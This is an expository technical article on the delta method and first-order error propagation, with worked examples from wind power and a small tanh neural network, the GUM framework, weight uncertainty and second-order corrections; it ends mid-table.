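# The delta method and error propagation for nonlinear functions, and their use with neural networks

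## The first-order rule for the variance of a transformed quantity

Error propagation is the calculation of how uncertain a result is when the quantities used to compute it are uncertain. Measurement scientists use that name, and statisticians use a close relative called the delta method. Both replace a curved function with its tangent at one point, because a straight line changes random variation in a simple and exactly known way. The calculation is more than a century old. It applies to neural networks because a trained network is a nonlinear function of its inputs and fitted weights, and either can be uncertain.

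Suppose a wind sensor reads 10 metres per second, and its readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second. An engineer wants to estimate the power that the wind carries through each square metre, and to know how uncertain that estimate is. The power is ½ρv³, where v is the wind speed and ρ is the density of the air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, so a speed of 10 metres per second gives 600 watts.

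### One uncertain quantity

Let X be the uncertain quantity, here the speed. Its mean μ is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. We write E for this kind of average, so μ = E(X). The variance σ² = E((X − μ)²) is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation σ is its square root, which has the same units as X. In practice we don't know μ exactly, so we use the reading in its place.

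A smooth function f has a Taylor expansion around the mean:

f(X) = f(μ) + f′(μ)(X − μ) + ½f″(μ)(X − μ)² + …

The first derivative f′(μ) is the slope of the curve at the mean, and the second derivative f″(μ) is the rate at which that slope changes. Keep the first two terms and drop everything from the squared term on. What remains is the tangent, and the whole of the approximation lies in this step. The next two steps are exact. The constant f(μ) shifts every value equally and so adds no spread. Multiplying X − μ by the slope multiplies every squared deviation by the slope squared. Hence

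Var f(X) ≈ f′(μ)²σ²,

or, for the standard deviation, |f′(μ)|σ. The same truncation puts the mean of f(X) at f(μ), since X − μ averages to zero; the dropped curvature term would have moved it by about ½f″(μ)σ².

In the wind example, the slope is 1.5 × 1.2 × 10² = 180 watts for each metre per second, so the standard deviation of the power is about 180 × 0.5 = 90 watts. A 5 percent uncertainty in speed becomes a 15 percent uncertainty in power. The exact values are easy to compute for a cubic function. If the sensor's errors are normal (Gaussian), the true standard deviation is 90.4 watts and the true mean is 604.5 watts, compared with first-order estimates of 90 and 600.

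Feiveson, in *Explanation of the delta method*, says the rule requires X to have a high probability of lying close enough to its mean for the Taylor approximation to hold. How close is enough depends on the function, and can be judged by comparing the slope at the mean with the slope across the range where X is likely to fall. Between 9.5 and 10.5 metres per second, the slope of the power curve rises from about 162 to about 198. These values are each about a tenth away from the slope at the mean, and the errors on the two sides largely cancel.

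### Several uncertain quantities

The density of the air is also uncertain, and its error may be related to the error in the speed. The covariance of two quantities Xᵢ and Xⱼ measures this relation and is defined as E((Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Xⱼ − μⱼ)). It is positive if their errors tend to have the same sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs, and zero if the quantities are independent. For a column X of d uncertain quantities, the covariance matrix Σ is the d-by-d table of all their covariances. Its diagonal entries are the variances, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

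If the function has several outputs, its slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, J, with one row for each output and one column for each uncertain quantity. Each entry is the derivative of that row's output with respect to that column's quantity, evaluated at the mean. If the engineer also wants the wind pressure, ½ρv², which is 60 pascals at these values, the Jacobian is as follows.

| | Density ρ | Speed v |
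|---|---|---|
| Power ½ρv³ | 500 | 180 |
| Pressure ½ρv² | 50 | 12 |

The derivation runs as before. The tangent approximation is f(X) ≈ f(μ) + J(X − μ). It leaves out all second derivatives, including the mixed ones, which describe how the sensitivity to one quantity changes with another (a given error in speed matters more in dense air). The deviation of the output is then J(X − μ). Its covariance matrix is the average of that column times its own transpose, the same numbers laid out as a row:

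E(J(X − μ)(X − μ)ᵀJᵀ) = J Σ Jᵀ.

J is constant, so it comes outside the average, giving the first-order approximation JΣJᵀ for the covariance of f(X). If f is linear, the expansion has no higher-order terms, so the formula is exact for any distribution of X with finite variances.

If the density has a standard deviation of 0.05 and its error is independent of the sensor's, density contributes 500 × 0.05 = 25 watts and speed contributes 90. The combined standard deviation is √(25² + 90²) = 93.4 watts, so the density error adds little. Experimenters often know error propagation only in this form, which omits covariances between the inputs. Omitting them assumes that the errors are uncorrelated, which is a separate assumption from the tangent approximation. Some wind sensors infer speed from a pressure difference and an assumed density, so overestimating the density makes them underestimate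 the speed. If the correlation between the two errors (their covariance divided by both standard deviations) is −0.5, the full formula gives 80.5 watts instead of 93.4.

The outputs are also correlated. With independent inputs again, J Σ Jᵀ gives a standard deviation of 6.5 pascals for the pressure and a correlation of 0.99 between pressure and power, because both depend mainly on the same speed. Combining the two results later as if they were independent will give the wrong uncertainty. The same applies to two units of a neural network that receive the same inputs.

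### An approximation in measurement, a theorem in statistics

The formula has two interpretations, with different guarantees. In measurement, the setting of the GUM (the international guide to expressing measurement uncertainty), the instrument determines the spread of the input. That spread is fixed, so the error of the tangent approximation also has a fixed size, which may or may not be small. The figures below are for the wind example, with normally distributed errors in the speed and a fixed density of 1.2.

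| Standard deviation of speed | Rule's value for power | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 90.4 |
| 1 | 180 | 183.6 |
| 2 | 360 | 388 |
| 3 | 540 | 633 |

In the last row, the rule understates the uncertainty by about 15 percent. The formula does not show this error because it uses only the slope at one point.

Statisticians are usually interested in an estimator, a quantity computed from a sample, whose spread shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the wind is steady and an engineer averages n independent readings from the poor sensor in the last row. The average has standard deviation 3/√n, which with 36 readings is 0.5, the same as in the first row. As n increases further, the relative gap between the rule and the exact value falls toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/n. The delta method makes this limiting result precise.

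Duchi (2021), in *The Delta Method*, states the theorem for a sequence of statistics Tₙ that estimate a parameter θ. It has three conditions:

- rₙ is a fixed, non-random sequence of numbers that grows without bound. In most applications it is √n.
- The magnified error rₙ(Tₙ − θ) converges in distribution to some random vector Z. This means that its probabilities approach those of Z as n grows.
- The function f, from d numbers to k numbers, is differentiable at θ, with Jacobian J there.

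It follows that the magnified error of the transformed estimate, rₙ(f(Tₙ) − f(θ)), converges in distribution to JZ. The difference between rₙ(f(Tₙ) − f(θ)) and J rₙ(Tₙ − θ) also converges to zero in probability, meaning that the chance of it exceeding any fixed positive amount goes to zero. This second result is stronger because it shows that, in a large sample, the curved function and its tangent give almost the same number on almost every draw, as well as almost the same distribution.

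If rₙ is √n and Z is normal with mean zero and covariance Σ, then JZ is normal with mean zero and covariance J Σ Jᵀ. This is the first-order propagation formula, and it holds exactly for the limiting distribution. Because Σ is the limiting covariance of the error multiplied by √n, the estimator has a covariance of roughly Σ/n and the transformed estimate has one of roughly J Σ Jᵀ/n. According to StatLect's *Delta method*, the theorem is usually used to obtain standard errors and confidence intervals for functions of parameters whose estimators are asymptotically normal, that is, normal in this limit.

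The proof is short. Differentiability at θ means that

f(θ + h) = f(θ) + Jh + R(h),

where the remainder R(h) becomes negligible compared with h as h goes to zero. Put h = Tₙ − θ and multiply through by rₙ:

rₙ(f(Tₙ) − f(θ)) = J rₙ(Tₙ − θ) + rₙR(Tₙ − θ).

Because rₙ(Tₙ − θ) converges in distribution, it stays bounded with high probability. Since rₙ grows to infinity, Tₙ − θ must shrink to zero. The length of the last term equals the length of rₙ(Tₙ − θ) times the ratio of the length of R(Tₙ − θ) to the length of Tₙ − θ. The first factor stays bounded and the second goes to zero, so the product goes to zero, which proves the second conclusion. The first conclusion then follows because J rₙ(Tₙ − θ) converges in distribution to JZ, since J is a fixed matrix, and adding a term that vanishes does not change a limiting distribution (Slutsky's theorem).

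The function needs to be differentiable only at θ, and Z need not be normal. If the derivative at θ is zero, the theorem still holds, but its limit is the constant zero, so a second-order version is needed.

One of Duchi's examples applies the theorem to the sample variance S² of n readings, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This is f(x, y) = y − x², where x is the average reading and y is the average squared reading. Measuring the readings X from their true mean leaves the sample variance unchanged and makes the derivatives at the true values 0 and 1, so only the uncertainty of the average square matters to first order. If the average fourth power of X is finite, √n(S² − σ²) therefore tends to a normal distribution with variance Var(X²). For normal readings Var(X²) is 2σ⁴, so the sample variance has a relative standard error of about √(2/n), or about 20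 percent for fifty readings. By the scalar rule, taking the square root halves the relative uncertainty, so the standard deviation of 0.5 in the wind example would be uncertain by about 10 percent if it came from fifty readings.

The theorem describes the limit as the spread goes to zero, so it doesn't establish how accurate the rule is for a measurement with a fixed σ. For example, the function f(x) = (x − μ)² has zero slope at the mean, so the rule gives zero variance for every σ. If X is normal, the true variance is 2σ⁴, and the rule misses all of it. This is consistent with the theorem because the standard deviation of f(X), √2 σ², becomes negligible compared with σ as σ shrinks.

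The theorem gives the variance of the limiting distribution, but at any finite sample size the variance of the transformed estimate may not exist. Suppose the estimate is the logarithm of the fraction of successes in n independent trials, each with success probability p. By the theorem, its standard error is about √((1 − p)/(pn)), which is 0.3 for p = 0.1 and n = 100. But there is always some chance of no successes, about 1 in 38,000 here, and the logarithm is then minus infinity, so the variance does not exist. The 0.3 is still sensible for setting the width of a confidence interval, because it describes the spread of the bulk of the distribution, but it is not the standard deviation of the estimate.

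A Berry–Esseen bound limits how far the distribution of a statistic can be from the normal distribution at a given sample size. Pinelis and Molzon (2009) derived such bounds for general nonlinear statistics and used them to bound the rate of convergence in the delta method when the statistic is a vector. Their applications include correlation coefficients, Student's statistic and maximum likelihood estimators (the parameter values that make the observed data most probable). For nearly all of these, the bounds appeared to be the first of their kind. However, a bound on the distance from normality does not bound the variance, as the example of the logarithm shows.

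Both readings apply to neural networks. Input uncertainty, meaning randomness in the inputs to a fixed, trained model, fits the measurement reading, since more training data will not reduce a camera's noise, for example. Weight uncertainty, meaning doubt about the fitted parameters because the training data were limited, is closer to the statistical reading, since more data can shrink it. Even then, the theorem applies only if the fitted weights settle around a definite θ with a known limiting distribution, which can't be assumed for a large network.

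### Who was first

Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out the error of a function of several observed quantities in his writings on least squares in the 1820s, before the calculation was called the delta method. Karl Pearson and Louis Filon addressed the same question for quantities that statisticians compute from samples in an 1898 paper on "probable errors". The probable error is the distance within which half of all errors fall, about 0.67 standard deviations for a normal distribution.

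MacMahon, who refereed the paper for the Royal Society in December 1897, judged that nobody had published a work of this merit since the time of Gauss (*Referee's report by Percy Alexander MacMahon*). In October, Pearson had assured the Society that only a few of the results coincided with those in a paper by Sheppard on normal curves, and that the methods were very different (*Letter from Karl Pearson*).

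Rhind's *Tables to Facilitate the Computation of the Probable Errors* credits Pearson and Filon with the general theory for skewed distributions, then describes a recognisable form of first-order propagation. Two constants, β₁ and β₂, describe the shape of such a distribution. Their probable errors and the correlation between them are enough to calculate the probable error of any other constant that depends on them, though the arithmetic was laborious enough to justify printed tables. This calculation is J Σ Jᵀ with two uncertain quantities and one output.

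By 1928 the derivation had a recognizably modern form. The psychologist Truman Kelley wanted the standard error of a difference between products of correlation coefficients. He added a small error Δ to each coefficient, multiplied out, and neglected the second-degree terms because they are smaller than the first-degree terms by a factor of about 1/√N, where N is the number of people in the sample. Then he squared and averaged the result. This is the argument of the theorem, without a proof that the neglected terms vanish in the limit.

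Joseph Doob supplied such a proof in 1935. A dispute over priority began in 2012, when Ver Hoef's *Who Invented the Delta Method?* identified the earliest article as a 1938 note by Robert Dorfman, who is rarely cited for it, in the obscure *Biometric Bulletin*. Dorfman, later an economist at Harvard, had recently finished his undergraduate studies and was working at the Worcester State Hospital, a Massachusetts asylum that published the journal. According to the blog post *Dawn of the δ-method* (2016), the statistician Stephen Portnoy objected in a letter to the editor that Doob's paper had appeared three years before Dorfman's, already referred to the "well-known δ-method", and cited earlier work by Kelley and the geneticist Sewall Wright. Doob presented his own theorem only as an interpretation of results that the method already gave.

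Doob called the method well known three years before Dorfman's note, so Dorfman did not invent it, though his note may still be the first article devoted to the method by name. Doob has the better claim to the theorem, and *Dawn of the δ-method* considers it plausible that he gave the first formal justification. The rule itself may have no identifiable inventor. *A History of the Delta Method and Some New Results* (2023), a review meant to uncover that history, starts by observing that nobody seems to know for certain when the first paper appeared or how anyone first conceived the idea.

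## Doing the calculation for a trained model

For a trained network, the first-order calculation has five steps:

1. Decide which quantities are uncertain: the inputs, the weights or both.
2. Obtain the covariance matrix Σ of those quantities.
3. Evaluate the Jacobian J at their means.
4. Form the product J Σ Jᵀ, which approximates the covariance of the outputs.
5. Report the result with an uncertainty budget, a table of how much each source contributes.

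The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, so it is small enough to work through by hand:

y = 2 tanh(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. The sums in brackets are the pre-activations of the hidden units. Suppose x₁ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, x₂ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. We treat the weights as exact for now.

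### The rule as metrologists state it

Metrologists, who study measurement, follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008). The GUM starts from a measurement model, Y = f(X₁, …, X_N), where Y is the measurand, or the quantity to be measured, and the Xs are the input quantities that determine it. The model can be an algorithm run on a computer instead of an explicit formula, so a trained network qualifies.

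Each input estimate xᵢ has a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ), which is its standard deviation. The derivative of f with respect to that input is its sensitivity coefficient cᵢ. The law of propagation of uncertainty combines them:

u²(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ²u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ cᵢcⱼ u(xᵢ)u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the large Σ signs denote sums and r is the correlation between two inputs. This is J Σ Jᵀ for a single output, multiplied out. The sensitivity coefficients are the entries of J, and the second sum collects the covariances.

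### Finding the covariance of the inputs

Standard uncertainties come from repeated readings or from other knowledge about the instrument. If the network receives the average of n independent readings, the standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of the readings divided by √n. In an example from JCGM, a calibration certificate gives an uncertainty of 240 micrograms "at the three standard deviation level", so the standard uncertainty is a third of that, 80 micrograms. If a handbook gives only limits of ±a, and all values between them are equally likely, the standard uncertainty is a/√3. If the network rescales its inputs, as most do, either the uncertainties need the same rescaling or f has to include the rescaling step.

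Correlations are easier to miss. In another of JCGM's examples, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, then connects them in series. All ten share the standard's error, so the chain has an uncertainty of 1 ohm. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm. A network's input errors are correlated in the same way when many channels come from one badly calibrated sensor. Simultaneous repeated readings can reveal such a correlation. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the shared cause as an extra input with its own uncertainty, which leaves the remaining errors independent.

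Particle physicists use classifiers to select events, and they need to know what fraction of a given kind of event the classifier accepts. According to the physics review *Machine Learning* (2025), this fraction is uncertain because the distribution of the inputs is uncertain. Physicists usually handle this with calibration measurements on real data, or by varying the parameters of a simulation. For an error in an individual input, the review instead recommends the ordinary propagation formula, because a learned model is not fundamentally different from any other function.

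### Evaluating the Jacobian

Software computes the Jacobian by automatic differentiation, which breaks f into simple steps with known derivatives, such as a weighted sum or a tanh, and combines those derivatives with the chain rule. The result is exact apart from rounding. The software can apply the chain rule forward from the inputs or backward from the outputs.

Both pre-activations in the example equal 0.5 at the means. Since tanh 0.5 = 0.462, the output is 2 × 0.462 − 0.462 = 0.462. The slope of tanh at 0.5 is s = 1 − 0.462² = 0.786.

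Forward mode starts from one input. When x₂ increases, the pre-activations change at rates 0.5 and −1, so the hidden units change at rates 0.5s and −s. The output weights are 2 and −1, so the output changes at rate 2(0.5s) + (−1)(−s) = 2s, or 1.573. A separate pass for x₁ gives 2s − s = s, or 0.786.

Reverse mode computes the derivatives with respect to both inputs in a single pass, starting from the output. The output's derivatives with respect to the two hidden units are 2 and −1, so its derivatives with respect to their pre-activations are 2s and −s. The input x₁ enters both pre-activations with weight 1, so the output's derivative with respect to x₁ is 2s − s = s. The input x₂ enters them with weights 0.5 and −1, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is s + s = 2s.

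In general, a forward-mode pass yields one column of the Jacobian and a reverse-mode pass yields one row. Forward mode therefore suits functions with few inputs, and reverse mode suits functions with few outputs. Training uses reverse mode because the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is a single number that depends on every weight.

For models that software cannot differentiate, JCGM gives a numerical substitute. The model is run twice for each input, once with the input raised by its standard uncertainty and once with it lowered by the same amount. Half the difference between the two outputs estimates cᵢu(xᵢ) directly. For the example, this gives 0.0786 and 0.3136, close to the exact products 0.0786 and 0.3146. The method also gives a usable answer for decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has zero slope almost everywhere.

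### The product and the budget

The law of propagation now gives the output variance, and its separate terms make up the budget.

| Source | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity | Contribution to variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.1 | 0.786 | 0.0062 | 5% |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 1.573 | 0.0990 | 76% |
| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | | | 0.0247 | 19% |
| Total | | | 0.1299 | 100% |

The output standard deviation is √0.1299, or about 0.360. Ignoring the correlation removes the third line and gives about 0.324, which is 10 percent too low. The correlation has its own line because there is no unique way to divide its contribution between the two inputs.

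An uncertainty budget shows which source of uncertainty is worth reducing. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) gives one for a length measurement in which calibration contributes 68 percent of the variance, repeatability 30 percent and the instrument's resolution 2 percent, so buying a finer scale would barely reduce the total uncertainty. In the network example, halving the uncertainty of x₂ would reduce the output's standard deviation to 0.208, while halving that of x₁ would reduce it only to 0.336.

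Metrologists often report an expanded uncertainty, which is the standard deviation multiplied by a coverage factor, usually 2. The result is then y = 0.46 ± 0.72. This interval covers about 95 percent of the possible values if the output is close to normally distributed. The variance formula does not require that assumption.

### Adding the weights

To include weight uncertainty, put the inputs x and the weights θ into one long column. The Jacobian becomes [J_x J_θ], with the derivatives for inputs and weights side by side, and the covariance matrix has four blocks. Multiplying out gives the joint formula, which Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, write as

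Σ_y ≈ J_x Σ_x J_xᵀ + J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ + J_x Σ_xθ J_θᵀ + J_θ Σ_θx J_xᵀ.

The first term comes from errors in the inputs and the second from errors in the weights. The last two contain the cross-covariance Σ_xθ, which describes how input errors and weight errors vary together.

In the example, the reverse pass has already computed most of the quantities needed for J_θ. The derivative for a weight is the derivative for the sum it feeds, times the value it multiplies. The two weights on x₁ have derivatives 2s × 0.5 = 0.786 and −s × 0.5 = −0.393, and each output weight has derivative 0.462. If the six weights have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the weight term is 0.0030 and the output's standard deviation rises from 0.360 to 0.365.

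The two weights on x₂ contribute nothing to this figure because the mean of x₂ is zero. Errors in these weights affect the output when x₂ differs from its mean, but the tangent approximation omits this effect because it is a product of two errors, one in the weight and one in x₂. Here it would add only about 0.0003 to the variance.

The cross-covariance is usually zero, since the noise in a new input has nothing to do with the data that trained the network. An exception is a sensor whose calibration error affected both the training data and the new reading. Another is a network that predicts the next state of a system and then receives its own prediction as input, as in weather forecasting. The same uncertain weights act at every step, so the state and the weights become correlated even if they start out independent. Adams and Venturi update the cross-covariance at each step by

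new Σ_xθ = J_x Σ_xθ + J_θ Σ_θ.

Suppose a model multiplies its state by the same weight w at each step, w is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the state starts at exactly 1. After ten steps the state is w¹⁰, which has slope 10 at w = 1, so its standard deviation is 0.10. The joint formula gives the same value if it includes the cross-covariance at every step. Without the cross-covariance it gives 0.032, because it then treats ten copies of one error as ten independent errors, as in the chain of resistors.

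Adams and Venturi tested the recursion on networks that imitate two chaotic systems. When they carried forward a single mean and covariance, the variances grew rapidly until the predictions became unstable. They got stable results by using a cloud of points, each with its own small covariance, and drawing a new cloud from it at intervals. Each redraw resets the cross-covariance to zero. Redrawing too often keeps the cloud too narrow, while redrawing too rarely lets the covariances grow beyond the region where the tangent is accurate.

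### Operation counts and low-rank covariances

In a fully connected network with P weights, one run takes about 2P operations, since each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. A forward differentiation pass from one input takes about another 2P, as does a reverse pass back to the inputs. Continuing the reverse pass to the weights adds about P more.

A network with 1,000 inputs, five hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and 10 outputs has about 5 million weights, so one run takes about 10 million operations. The approximate amount of computation needed for each Jacobian is as follows.

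| Jacobian | Forward mode | Reverse mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (10 × 1,000) | 1,000 passes, 10 billion operations | 10 passes, 100 million operations |
| Weights (10 × 5 million) | 5 million passes | 10 passes, 150 million operations |

The rest of the calculation takes little compute for the inputs. With d uncertain quantities and k outputs, multiplying J by Σ takes 2kd² operations, which is 20 million here, and multiplying the result by Jᵀ takes another 2k²d, or 200,000. The same calculation is impractical for the weights, because Σ_θ would have 25 trillion entries and fill about 100 terabytes.

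One simplification is to assume that the errors in the weights are independent, so that Σ_θ is diagonal. The variance of each output is then a sum over the weights of the squared derivative times the weight's variance. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, use this sum to measure each weight's contribution and penalise weights whose contribution differs strongly between types of image. They estimate the contributions with a single backward pass per batch of examples, which understates the work needed. An ordinary backward pass returns the sum of the gradients over the batch, but each example's gradient must be squared before summing, so the software has to keep the examples separate. An exact calculation for several outputs also needs a pass for each one.

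A low-rank factor keeps some of the correlations. Suppose that Σ = LLᵀ, where L has d rows but only r columns. Then

J Σ Jᵀ = (JL)(JL)ᵀ.

Each column of JL is the Jacobian times one column of L, and a forward pass computes this product if it starts from that column instead of from a single input. So r forward passes give the answer without forming J or Σ. If the two inputs of the small example were perfectly correlated, L would be the single column (0.1, 0.2), and one pass would give the output's standard deviation as 0.786 × 0.1 + 1.573 × 0.2 = 0.393.

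For the weights of the larger network, a forward pass takes about 4P operations, because both the weights and the activations change, so 20 passes (r = 20) take 400 million. Computing J_θ in reverse mode instead takes 150 million operations, and multiplying it by L takes another 2kPr, or 2 billion. When only one output matters, a single reverse pass followed by the multiplication takes fewer operations than the forward passes, about 215 million.

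Low-rank factors arise when a few shared causes produce most of the errors, or when the covariance comes from a small sample of weight vectors. Adams and Venturi, for example, estimate theirs from weights saved over several rounds of training. With n saved vectors, the columns of L are the vectors' deviations from their average, divided by √(n − 1). Because L assigns no variance to directions outside the span of its columns, a small sample can make the network look more certain than it is.

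### When the measurement model is itself learned

Scientists at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, have examined how far the GUM applies to machine learning. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes measurements that have no adequate physical model, such as tracing the effect of human activity on underwater sound. For these, the metrologist learns f from training data with known values of the inputs and the measurand, then uses it as the measurement model for new inputs.

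The GUM's conventional procedure assumes that the measurement model is known, but a learned model is an estimate from limited data. Adel and colleagues point out that passing input uncertainties through a fixed model therefore ignores the uncertainty of its parameters. They also find that many machine learning methods account for noise in the outputs but not in the inputs. The fixed-model calculation is still useful as part of the full uncertainty calculation, and *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) provides exact results for it without a tangent approximation.

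Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) note in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that, under the GUM, a metrologist can treat uncertain parameters as input quantities with their own covariance. This gives the joint formula again, so the GUM can in principle handle any learned regression model (one that predicts a number). The practical obstacle is obtaining Σ_θ for a large network.

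Even a good Σ_θ covers only uncertainty about the parameters of one chosen model. According to OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020), which is about measurement models, the choice of model should also contribute to the uncertainty. In one of its examples, four statistical models of the same measurements of copper in flour give 3.39, 3.21, 3.23 and 3.22 micrograms per gram. Their weighted average is 3.25, with a standard uncertainty of 0.17. The equivalent for neural networks is to train several different kinds of network and include the disagreement between them in the uncertainty.

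JCGM generally handles an inadequate model by adding an input quantity that represents what the model leaves out. For a network, this could be an error term with a sensitivity of 1 and a standard deviation estimated from test data. If that standard deviation were 0.15, the example's result would rise from 0.360 to 0.390. However, if the test inputs were as noisy as the new ones, the test errors would already include the effect of input noise, and adding this term would count that effect twice.

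OIML advises against using fitted models outside the range of their data, and the first-order rule does not detect when this happens. The uncertainty it gives can even be misleadingly small, because tanh flattens out for large values. If the mean of x₁ in the example were 5 instead of 0.5, the same input uncertainties would produce an output standard deviation of less than 0.0001. If the training data contained no inputs near 5, that figure would reflect only the flatness of the fitted curve.

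### Why classification needed its own framework

A classifier returns a label, such as "forest" or "cropland". Metrologists call this a nominal property, meaning that it has no magnitude and its values have no order. Labels therefore have no mean, standard deviation or derivative, so the law of propagation can't be applied to them. One document in the GUM series covers a kind of classification, the decision whether a product meets a specification, but only for fixed rules with no training phase.

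Bilson and colleagues proposed a framework in 2025 to fill this gap. It expresses uncertainty as a list of probabilities, one for each class, which takes the place of the probability density of a measured quantity. They distinguish five sources of uncertainty:

- errors in the training data
- inputs that do not contain enough information to separate the classes
- the choice of model
- the fitted parameters
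- errors in the new input

The joint formula covers only the last two. It can also be applied to a network's class probabilities, since those are numbers, but it then gives the spread of each probability, not the uncertainty of the label. To get the label's uncertainty, Bilson and colleagues average the class probabilities over the uncertain parameters. A tangent approximation doesn't capture the effect of this averaging, because to first order the uncertainty of the inputs and weights leaves the average probabilities unchanged.

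Summarizing the list of class probabilities as a single number loses information. Bilson and colleagues compare two predictions over six classes, both of which give the most likely class a probability of 0.5. In the first, the remaining five classes have 0.1 each. In the second, one of the remaining classes has 0.46. The entropy, a common measure of uncertainty that they scale to run from 0 to 1, is 0.84 for the first prediction and 0.50 for the second. They therefore recommend passing the whole list on to any later calculation.

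If class k has probability pₖ, and a later model gives a result with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ for that class, the overall mean is μ = Σ pₖμₖ and the variance is

Σ pₖσₖ² + Σ pₖ(μₖ − μ)².

Suppose a patch of land is forest with probability 0.8 and grassland with probability 0.2, and that forest stores 100 ± 10 tonnes of carbon per hectare and grassland 20 ± 5. The mean is 84 tonnes per hectare and the standard deviation is 33. Over 90 percent of the variance comes from uncertainty about the class. The first-order rule could supply the standard deviation σₖ within each class, but not the variance between classes.

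Bilson and colleagues tested the framework on satellite images of a 20-kilometre square in Scotland, using a simple statistical classifier that allows for errors in the images' atmospheric correction. They trained it on a tenth of the pixels from 2020. It misclassified 1.2 percent of the remaining 2020 pixels and 5.7 percent of the test pixels from 2021. The class probabilities were less certain in 2021, so they reflected some of the change, but they were also much less accurate. Their average error rose from 0.08 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than knowing only how common each class is.

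## Where the linear approximation fails and how to test it

As the wind sensor example showed, the first-order rule doesn't indicate how badly the tangent fits. We can calculate the terms the tangent leaves out to see which functions it approximates poorly and how fast the error grows.

### The leading errors for Gaussian inputs

Write the uncertain quantity as X = μ + σZ, where Z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and carry the Taylor expansion two terms further:

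f(X) = f + f′σZ + ½f″σ²Z² + ⅙f‴σ³Z³ + …

All derivatives are evaluated at μ. The averages of Z, Z², Z³ and Z⁴ are 0, 1, 0 and 3, so the mean of f(X) is f(μ) + ½f″σ² plus terms of order σ⁴.

The variance of a sum is the variance of each term plus twice the covariance of each pair:

- The linear term has variance f′²σ², which is the first-order rule.
- Z² has variance 3 − 1 = 2, so the quadratic term has variance ¼f″²σ⁴ × 2 = ½f″²σ⁴.
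- The linear and quadratic terms are uncorrelated, because Z³ averages to zero.
- The linear and cubic terms contribute 2 × f′σ × ⅙f‴σ³ × 3 = f′f‴σ⁴.

Everything else is of order σ⁶ or smaller, so

Var f(X) ≈ f′²σ² + (½f″² + f′f‴)σ⁴.

Dividing the correction by the first-order variance gives the rule's relative error, about σ²(½f″²/f′² + f‴/f′). Halving σ therefore cuts the relative error to a quarter. For the wind power at 10 metres per second, the expression in parentheses equals 0.04, so with a σ of 3, the correction should raise the variance by 36 percent and the standard deviation by 17 percent, from 540 watts to 630. The exact standard deviation is 633 watts.

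With several inputs, the second derivatives of one output form a matrix called the Hessian, H. The quadratic term is ½(X − μ)ᵀH(X − μ), and its average is ½tr(HΣ), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This equals half the sum of each entry of H times the matching entry of Σ. In the two-unit network of the previous section, both pre-activations have a variance of 0.03, and the second derivative of tanh at 0.5 is −0.727. The output weights are 2 and −1, so the shift is ½ × (2 − 1) × (−0.727) × 0.03 = −0.011. This moves the estimated mean output from 0.462 to 0.451, and the exact mean is 0.452.

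The formula for the mean shift holds for any distribution with covariance Σ, but the variance correction depends on the shape of the distribution. If X is uniformly distributed, the correction is (0.2f″² + 0.6f′f‴)σ⁴. Skewness adds a larger term, f′f″ times the average cubed deviation from the mean.

The GUM listed the extra variance terms in a note, but its main text never mentioned that nonlinearity also shifts the estimate, as Bich (2025) points out in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*. A committee draft, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), adds the shift for independent normal inputs. The resulting amendment, ISO's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026), was approved in July 2026.

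Some users may resist the correction because 600 watts is also a defensible estimate. The wind power has a mean of 604.5 watts but is as likely to lie below 600 as above it. Bich accepts that the most probable value of a skewed distribution may be closer to the truth than its mean. The GUM nevertheless uses the mean and standard deviation because they are comparatively easy to carry into later calculations.

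### Why the usual second-order formula can make matters worse

Textbooks on tracking and control often give a shorter correction. For one input, Hendeby and Gustafsson, in *On Nonlinear Transformations of Gaussian Distributions*, write it as

Var f(X) ≈ f′²σ² + ½f″²σ⁴.

This is the exact variance of the second-order Taylor polynomial of f at the mean, so it is exact when f is quadratic. For other functions it omits the term f′f‴σ⁴, which is of the same order as the σ⁴ term it keeps, because f is truncated after its quadratic term before the variance is taken. The GUM's note includes both terms.

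Let f(X) = sin X, where X is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². At the mean, f′ = 1, f″ = 0 and f‴ = −1. The usual second-order formula gives a variance of σ², the same as the linear approximation, because its correction term depends only on f″. The full correction also includes f‴ and gives σ² − σ⁴, which is close to the exact variance, (1 − e^(−2σ²))/2, when σ is small.

The usual second-order formula can only raise the variance estimate, because the ½f″² in its correction is never negative. For functions that level off, the estimate needs to be lowered. For the two-unit network, the first-order standard deviation is 0.3604 and the usual second-order formula raises it to 0.3617, but the exact value is 0.3575. Including the third derivatives gives 0.3578.

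The table compares the formulas for four functions of a normal X with mean 0.

| Function | σ | First-order variance | Usual second-order | With f′f‴ | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin X | 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
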